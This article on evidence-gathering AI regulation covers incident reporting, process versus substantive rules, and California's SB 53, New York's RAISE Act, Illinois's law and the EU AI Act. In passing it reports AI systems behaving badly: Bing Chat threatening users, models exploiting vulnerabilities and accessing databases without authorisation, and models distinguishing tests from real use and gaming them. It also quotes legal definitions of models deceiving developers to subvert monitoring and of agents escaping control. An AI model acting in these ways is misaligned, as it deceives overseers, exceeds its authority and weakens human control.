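# Regulation that gathers evidence about AI risks: incident reporting, research access, monitoring and funded research

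## What evidence-seeking regulation is

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have to make decisions before anyone has measured its risks well. The companies they regulate hold much of the information that would help, such as test results, records of misuse and the internal history of a model that went wrong. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives Microsoft's Bing Chat as an example of selective disclosure. After Microsoft announced this web-browsing assistant in February 2023, users found that it sometimes turned hostile and even threatened them. Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that had led to the behaviour, so outsiders could learn little from it.

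A regulator in this position may entrench a policy that does not work if it writes rules too early, but waiting too long leaves society exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma". By the time the report appeared in November 2026, some of the risks were no longer hypothetical, as models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and accessed outside databases without authorisation.

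Evidence-seeking regulation, one response to the dilemma, consists of rules meant mainly to identify, study and deliberate about risks, and only secondarily to restrict what developers do. It usually includes duties to report incidents, access for outside researchers, public bodies that monitor AI, and public funding for research on the risks.

Casper and his co-authors, computer scientists at MIT and the Montreal institute Mila, set out the idea in February 2025 in response to a series of calls for "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, arguing that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress had written to him that there was "little scientific evidence" of the mass-casualty harms the bill addressed. Casper and his co-authors agree that evidence is indispensable, but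 argue that if it is missing, the first goal of regulation must be to produce it.

California's next attempt was similar. Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law than the one he had vetoed, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's note *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In the statute's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature speaks of building a "robust and transparent evidence environment" and says that some developers' voluntary reporting is too patchy to protect the public.

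### Process rules and substantive rules

Casper and colleagues' argument depends on the distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may build or deploy. Process regulation governs how they work, for instance what they must document, assess and report. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive because it changes what a manufacturer may sell. A duty to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule, since the manufacturer can keep selling the same biscuit but has to find out what is in it and tell the buyer.

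A substantive rule or a process rule can address the same AI risk. For example, a model might give expert help to someone making a biological weapon. A substantive rule would forbid the release of any model with that ability. To enforce it, a regulator needs a test for the ability, a failing score, and some reason to trust both. A process rule would require the developer to run tests and hand over the results. That can work before anyone has agreed on a failing score, and regulators could later use the results to set one.

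On this view, limited scientific understanding can therefore be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is also a reason to go ahead with process rules. Starting with process rules has support both from researchers who would like more regulation and from AEI, a Washington think tank that generally favours free markets. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

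Evidence-seeking regulation only partly overlaps with process regulation. A public institute that tests models, or a research grant, can produce evidence without putting a duty on any developer. Some process rules, meanwhile, add little to anyone's knowledge of risk. One example is the EU AI Act's requirement that every provider of a general-purpose model have a copyright policy, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

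Actual statutes also mix process with substance. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, but it requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it writes and publishes. Any limits in that framework therefore bind the company, though the company decides how strict they are. The EU goes further. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* lists powers to require measures that reduce a risk and to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

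### The fifteen objectives

Casper and colleagues turn the idea into 15 objectives for regulators. They describe every one as process-based and "risk-agnostic", meaning that a government can adopt it without first deciding which AI risks matter most. The objectives fall into four groups:

- Institutions: (1) a governance institute that researches risks, evaluates systems and curates good practice.
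- Documentation by developers: (2) registration of frontier models, released or not; (3) intended uses and behaviour, with basic facts such as scale; (4) internal risk assessments; (5) risk assessments by an independent third party; (6) plans to reduce risks to society; (7) regular reports on uses and impacts after release; (8) security measures; (9) computing resources, their suppliers and location; (10) shutdown procedures.
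- Accountability: (11) availability of the documents, redacted for the public and unredacted for the authorities; (12) a power for courts to compare a defendant's documentation with that of its peers.
- Risk-mitigation practices: (13) labels on AI-generated content; (14) protection and incentives for whistleblowers; (15) timely reporting of substantial incidents.

Under the documentation items, a developer would have to record whether it has protocols for switching off the systems it controls, and which ones. A developer with none could comply by saying so. Developers would also have to describe their security measures at a high level, but would not have to meet a minimum standard. The two accountability items are meant to keep this paperwork from becoming perfunctory, since a developer that expects a court to compare its file with a competitor's has a reason to complete it properly.

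Labelling is the weakest fit for the process category, because it changes the output that users receive. The list also includes little on outside researchers, mainly third-party risk assessment and a duty on developers to say whether they offer a safe harbour (a promise not to penalise people who test a system in good faith). It omits public funding for research outside a government institute, although funding is one of the more direct ways to obtain evidence.

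### From hazard to harm

Evidence about risk can come from several stages on the path to an injury, and their names are easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to reorder stock. The agent's account also has permission, by mistake, to edit patients' dosage records. That permission is a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm but has not yet produced an event.

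An incident is any event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. One day the agent overwrites a dose, and a pharmacist notices before anyone dispenses the drug. This incident is a near miss. Later the agent overwrites another dose, nobody notices, and a patient is injured by taking twice the proper amount. This is also an incident, and the injury is the harm.

Other bodies define incidents differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Defining AI incidents and related terms* in 2024. Under its definitions, an "AI incident" requires actual harm, while potential harm is an "AI hazard". The definition of a serious hazard, reproduced in techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*, covers events as well as circumstances that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident, so a near miss counts as a hazard. Expert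 groups and policymakers deliberated over the definitions for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, the OECD's own account.

Because of this difference, two databases could hold identical facts and differ tenfold in their incident totals. If the pharmacy agent overwrites ten doses and staff catch nine, this counts as one hazard and ten incidents under the terms used here, with nine of the incidents being near misses. An official applying the OECD's terms event by event would record one incident and put the nine caught errors in the same category as the faulty permission.

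Designers of reporting systems also have to choose how far along this path an event must get before anyone has to report it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists this "level of risk materialization" among seven dimensions on which such systems vary. Waiting for harm gives the least ambiguous evidence, but someone has to be hurt first. Hazards can be found earlier. An outside researcher with access to the pharmacy's system could have found the open permission before the first overwritten dose. But many hazards never injure anyone, and a list of them doesn't show how often they do.

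### Four laws

Most working examples of evidence-seeking regulation for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, come from three American state laws and one part of the EU's AI Act.

| Law | Covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million | 1 January 2026 |
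| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | 1 January 2027; safety framework and independent audit from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | All providers of such models on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumptively those above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025; for models on the market before that date, 2 August 2027 |

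The operations in the table are the elementary calculations a computer performs while training a model. Casper and colleagues concede that the number of operations is a rough stand-in for risk. They defend using it, arguing that governments may have no other workable measure until they have agencies able to evaluate models well, and that under a process rule a badly placed threshold mostly creates extra paperwork for some company.

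The three state laws are similar by design. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. Amendments on 27 March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act was signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. It closely tracks the other two laws in definitions and structure, and adds an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

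The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be in the EU's systemic-risk class but falls outside all three state laws. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can change the threshold, and it can also add a model below it to the class, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In California, changing the threshold requires the legislature to act. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to the definitions to the legislature every year, starting on or before 1 January 2027.

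The laws also begin to cover a model at different stages. The state laws apply to whoever trains a frontier model, even if the company keeps it for its own use. The EU's definition, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, providers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission has been able to enforce the EU duties since 2 August 2026.

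None of the four laws is as risk-agnostic as the 15 objectives. The state laws cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. These laws will produce little evidence about other harms, such as discrimination or small harms that add up. The EU's systemic risks include harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, so the evidence its regulators collect should be broader.

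### How the 2025 country comparison has aged

Casper and colleagues also scored Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the United States on each objective as of February 2025. The EU was far ahead, with nine objectives met, five partly met and one missing. The United States met one by having an AI Safety Institute, and received partial marks for two proposals that were never enacted. The UK and Canada received credit only for having an institute.

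At the state level, the American column is now badly out of date. SB 53 provides for internal risk assessments, plans to reduce risk, descriptions of security measures, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which the table marked as absent. It partly covers two more items. Developers must publish basic information about each new model, but this need not include its scale. They must also publish their safety documents in redacted form, but they keep the unredacted versions and need not give them to the state.

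Two more cells have partly changed. From January 2027, large developers must file disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. This in effect registers the company, its owners and its contact people, whereas Casper and colleagues wanted each model registered. The audit under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes close to independent third-party assessment. But the auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the law, so a developer could pass with a dangerous model that it had documented faithfully.

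The partial mark for labelling in the EU column is out of date, because since 2 August 2026 the EU has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated content and labels on deepfakes. The row for comparing developers' documentation in court was empty for all seven jurisdictions in 2025, and the three state laws do not change that.

A newer survey is broader but less detailed. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), written by a group based mainly at Chinese research institutions, examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. It found that most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

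## Deciding whether to gather evidence first or act at once

If good evidence about AI risks would turn up by itself, a government could postpone even its cheapest rules until then. Casper and colleagues doubt that it will. Their argument for evidence-seeking regulation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The existing evidence about AI risks is biased, and policymakers who rely on it will neglect some risks.
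2. Waiting does not cure the bias.
3. Process rules would produce better evidence at little cost.
4. Ignorance about the risks is therefore a reason to pass process rules now.

The conclusion also assumes that better evidence could change a decision and would come in time to do so. An incident register that no official would ever act on isn't worth even a small cost. Timing also makes the evidence dilemma hard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, attributes the dilemma to AI systems improving quickly while evidence of their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess.

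### Gaps in the existing evidence

Developers choose what to publish about their own systems, as Microsoft did with Bing Chat. According to Casper and colleagues, outsiders could get the code and methods behind most leading models before 2020. Companies have published less since then.

Some harms are so hard to measure that they would stay obscure even if companies published everything. Casper and colleagues compare two kinds of social bias in language models. A tester can easily catch a model making a hostile statement about a demographic group, and the developer can train it to stop. The same model may still describe members of different groups in subtly different terms, which takes much more work to detect. Ren and colleagues, in a review that Casper and colleagues cite, found that many standard tests meant to measure how harmless a model is mostly reflected how capable it is. Bengio and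 colleagues report that testing has since become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

There is no data on harms that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and Casper and colleagues cite those successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. By contrast, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are meaningless, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against, and that governments should not act on those estimates.

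*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at Governor Newsom's request, accepts a wider range of evidence, including simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies. It points out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. Forecasts about AI are less well supported, because physicists have a well-tested theory of nuclear explosions, whereas the report describes current techniques for evaluating AI as "nascent and ad hoc". Still, the example shows that observed harm is not the only kind of evidence.

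The evidence also depends on who does the research. Most AI researchers come from a handful of countries, and they tend to have benefited from new technology. Casper and colleagues argue that research on fairness in AI has concentrated on race and gender as Western societies discuss them, and so tends to neglect caste and religious conflict in India.

Ties to industry may skew the research further. In *Smokescreen*, Hiscott (2025) cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 per cent of AI faculty and 97 per cent of ethics faculty had at some point been funded or employed by large technology companies. These figures are weak evidence about any particular finding, since "at some point" could mean one small grant ten years earlier. Hiscott also mentions studies in which industry-funded research tended to favour the funder's industry, but these are about industry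 funding in general, not AI.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for industry influence in 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from US federal agencies. Companies' comments contained less evidence than most, which is evidence against the idea that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and civil society groups cited 2.3 times as many.

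Trade associations, which typically represent industry, cited 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses and more than three times as many legal sources, so the figures for businesses alone understate how much evidence industry supplies. Citation counts also don't measure quality or include what companies tell officials privately. Still, the finding weakens the version of the first premise in which industry dominates the evidence at every stage.

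The bias doesn't always hide risk, either. Some heads of AI companies stress the dangers of their own products, and Hiscott mentions a cynical explanation, that they want regulators to see them as the only people able to solve the problem. The first premise is therefore sound if "biased" means incomplete in predictable places, but it isn't a reason to expect the missing evidence to reveal large risks.

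### Why the gaps persist

Companies have a legal motive not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote a guide for businesses from the legal website FindLaw, which warns that an engineer who emails a supervisor about a possible design flaw may implicate the company in a later lawsuit. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California case, as a precedent for using a company's internal communications about a risk against it in court. If companies follow such advice, a regulator who waits ten years may find no records. A legal duty to document removes this motive for silence, at least for the matters it covers.

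The tobacco industry kept records of its research but hid them. Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and one by the American Cancer Society in 1954 found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers. Internal documents described by Bommasani and colleagues in the California report show that manufacturers' own research had confirmed the harm. One executive stated, "Doubt is our product." In public, manufacturers emphasised uncertainty, and they supported organisations that would call for more studies.

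In 1965, a year after the US Surgeon General linked cigarettes to lung cancer, a cancer doctor still told Congress not to act without "reasonably positive evidence". The first federal regulation, in 1966, required a single line on the packet saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Litigation eventually made the companies' evidence public. In a 1998 settlement, the four largest manufacturers agreed to payments that the California report puts at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

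Fossil-fuel companies had good forecasts as well. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade body, that carbon dioxide was likely to warm the planet and that its concentration could realistically rise by 25 per cent by 2000. ExxonMobil's researchers later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 per cent accuracy. An engineer, John Laurmann, warned the Petroleum Institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a policy booklet that played down the problem.

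Evidence of harm already existed in both the tobacco and oil industries, and waiting did not bring it to light. However, people remember these cases because the hazards turned out to be real, and they rarely retell cases in which an industry asked for more research and was right. The tobacco and oil cases therefore show that a call for evidence can be a pretext, but not how often it is one. Bommasani and colleagues also decline to assume that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. Many AI developers have published safety frameworks and spoken of the need for transparency, though it is not yet clear whether they will follow through.

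Governments could try to fill the gaps with their own research. The Harvard law professor Stephenson (2011), in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, explains why they usually do too little. An official who studies a question before deciding puts in most of the time and effort, while other people get nearly all the benefit of a better decision. When several officials share a decision, each can also leave the studying to the others.

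In Stephenson's example, an agency is considering a pollution rule whose benefit might be 100, 50 or 0, with chances of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. Its cost is equally likely to be 40 or 60. The average benefit equals the average cost, so adopting the rule without learning more is worth 0 on average. Learning the benefit first would be worth 12.5, because the agency could then drop the rule if the benefit turned out to be 0. Learning the cost would be worth 5, and learning both would be worth 15.

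But the agency, not the legislature, bears the cost of research, which is 12 for studying the policy's benefit and 4 for studying its cost. On net, the agency gains 0.5 from studying only the benefit and 1 from studying only the cost, but loses 1 from studying both. So it studies only the cost, even though it values the policy exactly as the legislature does. Officials who bear the cost of research have a reason of their own to prefer studying whatever is easy to measure.

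Requiring developers to hand over test results moves some of the research cost from officials to companies, which makes officials more likely to look at the harder questions. A study committee with no new data does much less to encourage this. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 US states had set up AI committees and that 18 had published reports. The reports consistently emphasised benefits over risks, and their discussion of risks tended to be cursory.

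Waiting does produce some evidence. Bengio and colleagues note that, over the year before their February 2026 report, more evidence emerged of criminals and state-linked groups using AI in cyberattacks, much of it from AI companies' own analyses. Several companies also added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled fraud and blackmail remained limited. The second premise is strongest for evidence that outsiders cannot collect without help, such as rates of harm and companies' internal records.

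### What process rules cost

Developers may object that even paperwork is a burden, but Casper and colleagues argue that it is far lighter than substantive rules. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the heaviest items, such as risk assessments and releasing models in stages. This makes the third premise plausible for the largest companies. But Casper and colleagues do not estimate how much money or staff time the paperwork would take, and a requirement can be less burdensome than a ban and still be a heavy burden.

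A law that requires what companies already do might add little. Hiscott answers that large technology companies have broken voluntary safety agreements before, so a law would help by holding them to their promises. Smaller companies have made fewer promises and have fewer people to fill in forms. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues caution against burdensome requirements that favour incumbents. The state laws partly address this by imposing their fuller duties only on developers with large revenues.

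Part of the burden on developers is legal risk. If courts can compare developers' documents, a candid risk assessment could later help someone sue the company that wrote it. Casper and colleagues want developers to face this risk, but it could also lead companies to write assessments that are complete yet uninformative.

Another objection is that process rules may lead to restrictions on what developers build, because a register and a stream of incident reports could give a government reasons to impose them. Hiscott thinks this is unlikely because legislators would have to pass new substantive rules. That doesn't answer the objection, which is that process rules would make substantive rules easier to pass.

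Casper and colleagues give a better answer. They accept that regulation and liability tend to expand, but argue that if process rules lead to stricter ones, it will be because the evidence persuaded policymakers, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information about what it consumes. This argument assumes that the evidence gives a fair picture. A system that collects only incidents records a product's harms but not its benefits, so legislators who read its reports need another source of information about the benefits.

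### The case for a high evidentiary standard

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) is the main statement of the opposing view, a short article that 17 academics published five days before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. They argue that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risk should meet a high standard, and they warn that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risk may do more harm than good. A high standard is reasonable when a mistake would do serious harm and be hard to reverse. For example, a ban on releasing a type of model could deprive millions of people of a useful product because of a danger that turned out not to exist.

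The article supports evidence-seeking rules much more than its reputation suggests. It backs investment in risk research, reporting of adverse events and early warning of dangerous capabilities, and says that transparency requirements for advanced models would make their risks easier to analyse. It also suggests that a registry of capable models might help. Casper and colleagues object that it specifies no particular role for regulators in most of these measures, and that its four milestones are "unworkably vague". The first milestone, a taxonomy of risks, arguably already existed when the article was published.

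They also point out that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies that AI regulation might affect. One was Meta's vice-president for AI research, and the others had co-founded companies including World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. The article listed only their academic affiliations. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that the piece gave their personal views, but the note did not name the companies. The group's longer version of its case, published in July 2025, named company roles, including those at World Labs, Databricks and Together AI. Leaving out the ties was a lapse, because readers of a political article should know who might profit from it. The omission doesn't affect whether the argument is right, and the article endorsed transparency requirements that could apply to some of the same companies.

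Since then the two sides have moved closer together. Rishi Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which recommends several forms of "evidence-generating policy" and cites both his 2024 article and its critics in support. The report also backs whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and reporting of adverse events. Bommasani and Stephen Casper were both in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers around the world agree, likewise recommends that policymakers set up reporting systems to generate evidence from frontier developers.

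Some other advocates of evidence-based policy have not moved as far. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing regulation until they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Read strictly, this would rule out new process rules as well as substantive ones. But governments need information from developers to measure marginal risk, so this position can delay the rules that would provide it.

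People who agree on the principle can also disagree about what counts as highly committal. For example, critics of SB 1047 wanted better evidence before the state acted. But a writer for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described the bill in 2024 as forcing companies to draw up safety commitments and keep to them, without dictating what the commitments should be. By that description, the bill was largely a process rule.

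A demanding standard of proof can encourage research. Stephenson observes that a prosecutor who must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt has more reason to investigate than one who needs only slightly more evidence for guilt than against it. But if the standard is so high that officials expect to fail whatever the research finds, they will not do the research. Stephenson cites a history of American car safety that describes how courts demanded ever more rigorous evidence for design standards until the Department of Transportation gave up on them and turned to recalling unsafe models after sale.

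The standard also has no such effect on anyone who prefers the status quo and can keep it by doing nothing. That describes many AI developers, who hold much of the evidence and face no new restriction as long as it stays incomplete. A high standard for substantive rules therefore works best when developers also have a duty to disclose. *Evidentiary Standards and Information Acquisition in Public Law* (Stephenson 2008) describes another option, in which a court or other overseer allows an agency to act once it has made a serious research effort, whatever the research finds. This keeps the incentive to study without requiring proof that may be unobtainable.

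### When a study is worth the wait

Suppose a government suspects a particular hazard and could adopt a substantive rule against it. The rule would cost society 10 and prevent a harm of 100 if the hazard is real. The government could also commission a study first. The study would detect a real hazard 80 per cent of the time and, if there is no hazard, raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. Assume for now that the study is free and that no harm occurs before it ends.

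If the hazard has an 8 per cent chance of being real, doing nothing has an expected loss of 8 and adopting the rule has a loss of 10, so a government that had to decide today should do nothing. Doing a study first lowers the expected loss. There is a 6.4 per cent chance that the hazard is real and the study catches it, in which case the government adopts the rule and loses 10. There is a 1.6 per cent chance that the hazard is real and the study misses it, for a loss of 100. There is a 9.2 per cent chance of a false alarm, which leads to an unnecessary rule and a loss of 10. The expected loss with the study is therefore 0.64 + 1.6 + 0.92, or about 3.2.

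| Chance that the hazard is real | Do nothing | Adopt the rule now | Study first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 8 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 6.4 |

The value of information is the amount by which learning something before deciding reduces the expected loss. Here it is 4.8 when the chance is 8 per cent (8 minus 3.2) and 3.6 when the chance is 20 per cent (10 minus 6.4). A study that cost more than the value of its information would not be worth commissioning.

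More generally, if *p* is the chance that the hazard is real, the expected loss from studying first is 1 + 27*p*, which is lower than the loss from either alternative when *p* is between about 1.4 and 33 per cent. A sceptic who puts the chance at 2 per cent and would otherwise do nothing can therefore support the same free study as a pessimist who puts it at 30 per cent and would otherwise act at once. But neither should pay much for the study, because it lowers the expected loss by only about 0.5 for the sceptic and 0.9 for the pessimist. The reduction is largest, at 6.3, for someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent, where acting at once and doing nothing have the same expected loss.

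The example also shows how much harm biased evidence can do. Suppose that the developer withholds its internal tests, so that the study detects only 30 per cent of real hazards. At an initial chance of 20 per cent, a clean result would still leave a 16 per cent chance that the hazard is real. The rule is worth adopting above 10 per cent, so the government should adopt it whatever the study finds, and the study is worthless. A government that trusted the clean result would have an expected loss of 15.4, which is worse than if it had not commissioned the study. At this starting point, the study has to detect more than 60 per cent of real hazards to be useful. Access to developers' data may determine whether a study reaches that level, so process rules can make studying first the right choice.

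The main argument against studying first is that it delays the rule. Suppose the chance of a real hazard is 20 per cent and a share *f* of the harm would occur before the study's result. Studying first then loses 6.4 + 16*f*, because the rule comes too late to prevent that share in the 16 per cent of cases where the hazard is real and the study detects it. This exceeds the loss of 10 from acting now when *f* is above 22.5 per cent. At an 8 per cent chance, where the alternative is to do nothing, studying first is better until *f* reaches about three-quarters. A government should therefore accept less delay when it already thinks a hazard is likely.

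Delay can also make the eventual rule more expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite the early internet, whose designers built it for a small community of users who trusted one another. A 1976 article already described how hard the operating systems of the day were to secure. In 1988 a student's program, the Morris worm, compromised between 5 and 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day, and the weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial and harder to redesign. In the example with a 20 per cent chance, studying first remains the better choice until delay raises the cost of the rule from 10 to 25.

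All these figures are invented, and a real regulator would have to guess most of them. The calculation is useful mainly for showing which guesses matter. A government choosing between study and action needs a rough idea of how good the study would be and how much harm would occur before it finished, but it may not need agreement on how likely the hazard is.

### Acting while the study runs

A government can also adopt a provisional rule and study the hazard while the rule is in force. In the 20 per cent case, if 30 per cent of the harm would occur before the study's result, studying first without a rule has an expected loss of 11.2, compared with 10 for acting at once. A provisional rule might cost 2 and prevent all the harm during the study. If the study raised an alarm, the government would adopt the permanent rule for a further 10. Otherwise it would let the provisional rule lapse. The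 expected loss would then be 7.2, lower than either alternative.

The provisional rule might, for example, limit a new model to vetted customers until the tests are complete. It has to prevent a little over half of the harm that would otherwise occur during the study. If it prevents less, adopting the permanent rule at once is still better.

Action can also improve the evidence. Stephenson notes that a government might run a pilot programme that is not worth its cost in itself, because the results will help it design a general policy. But a provisional rule can hinder learning. If it keeps a model from the public entirely, nobody can observe how people would use it.

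The calculation assumes that the government will drop the provisional rule after a clean result. Officials may be reluctant to drop it because they could be blamed if harm followed, and companies that have adapted to the rule may prefer to keep it. The provisional rule would then become a permanent rule adopted on weak evidence, which is what Bommasani, Arora and colleagues warned against. An expiry date helps because the government then has to make a new decision to keep the rule.

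A study needs a deadline for the same reason. Stephenson describes "paralysis by analysis", in which further study does harm by prolonging a bad status quo. Someone who profits from the status quo could prolong it by asking for another study whenever one ends, as the tobacco companies did.

Tran and colleagues similarly suspect that industry's calls for evidence-based AI policymaking may be a delay tactic, because businesses cite little evidence in their own comments. They did not record which policies each comment supported, so their data cannot show whether this is true. Official study does not always replace action, however. According to research cited by Migineishvili and colleagues, states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws, although states that already wanted such laws may have been the ones that set up committees.

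The writer for Transformer suggested that people who ask for evidence before regulation should be willing to name in advance the findings that would lead them to act. Checking whether they will do so is a simpler way to tell a sincere request for evidence from a pretext.

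## Defining which events must be reported

A law that requires companies to report incidents must define which events count. If the definition is too narrow, the regulator will not learn of some serious failures, and if it is too broad, officials will receive more reports than they can read. The law's drafters have to decide whether to require reports only after harm has occurred, whether to cover models still in training or testing, which kinds of event to include, how severe they must be, and who judges whether an event qualifies.

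### The definitions in use

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report every "critical safety incident". In the statute's text, which AGORA reproduces, the term covers four kinds of event:

- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights", if it "results in death or bodily injury". The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model.
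- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- Deception, where a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" its controls or monitoring. This counts only "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

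The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four clauses word for word, and so does SB 315 as the Illinois General Assembly passed it.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI ..." one of four harms (quoted in Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). These are a person's death or serious harm to their health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", and "serious harm to property or the environment". Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Commission's non-binding guidance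 counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

In October 2026, the US federal standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) published a much wider, voluntary definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI. In an "SI control incident", one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" that the operator imposed to define the task or to keep humans in charge. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so".

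### Harm done, or near misses too

The binding definitions mostly cover events that have already caused harm. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that the deception clause is the only part of SB 53 that can trigger a report before harm is confirmed, and that infringements of fundamental rights are a partial exception in the EU. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* describes the other three Californian clauses as requiring an injury or death, although more than $1 billion of property damage would also satisfy the catastrophic-risk clause.

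Under SB 53, a developer that discovers someone has copied its model's weights has to report the theft only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. The thief will run the copy on other machines, where the developer cannot see what it does, so the developer would probably learn of an injury from the news, if at all. By then the state could do little to prevent it.

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* argues for acting before harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly probable if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the path to the harm and the harm itself. Weight theft can meet all three conditions. They are hard to apply, though, because a company that sees only half of the path has to estimate how likely the final harm is. A statute could more simply make any theft of a frontier model's weights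 reportable, whatever follows.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act did something like this. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* says it covered any event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, even if no such harm had occurred. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Examples of reportable events included a model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user" and a critical failure of technical or organisational controls. The National Law Review also lists the theft, accidental release or escape of weights. The 2026 amendments replaced this definition with California's before it took effect.

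California's narrow definition is consistent with the rest of SB 53, which a California State Assembly analysis described as taking "a very light-touch approach" and as much narrower than the vetoed SB 1047.

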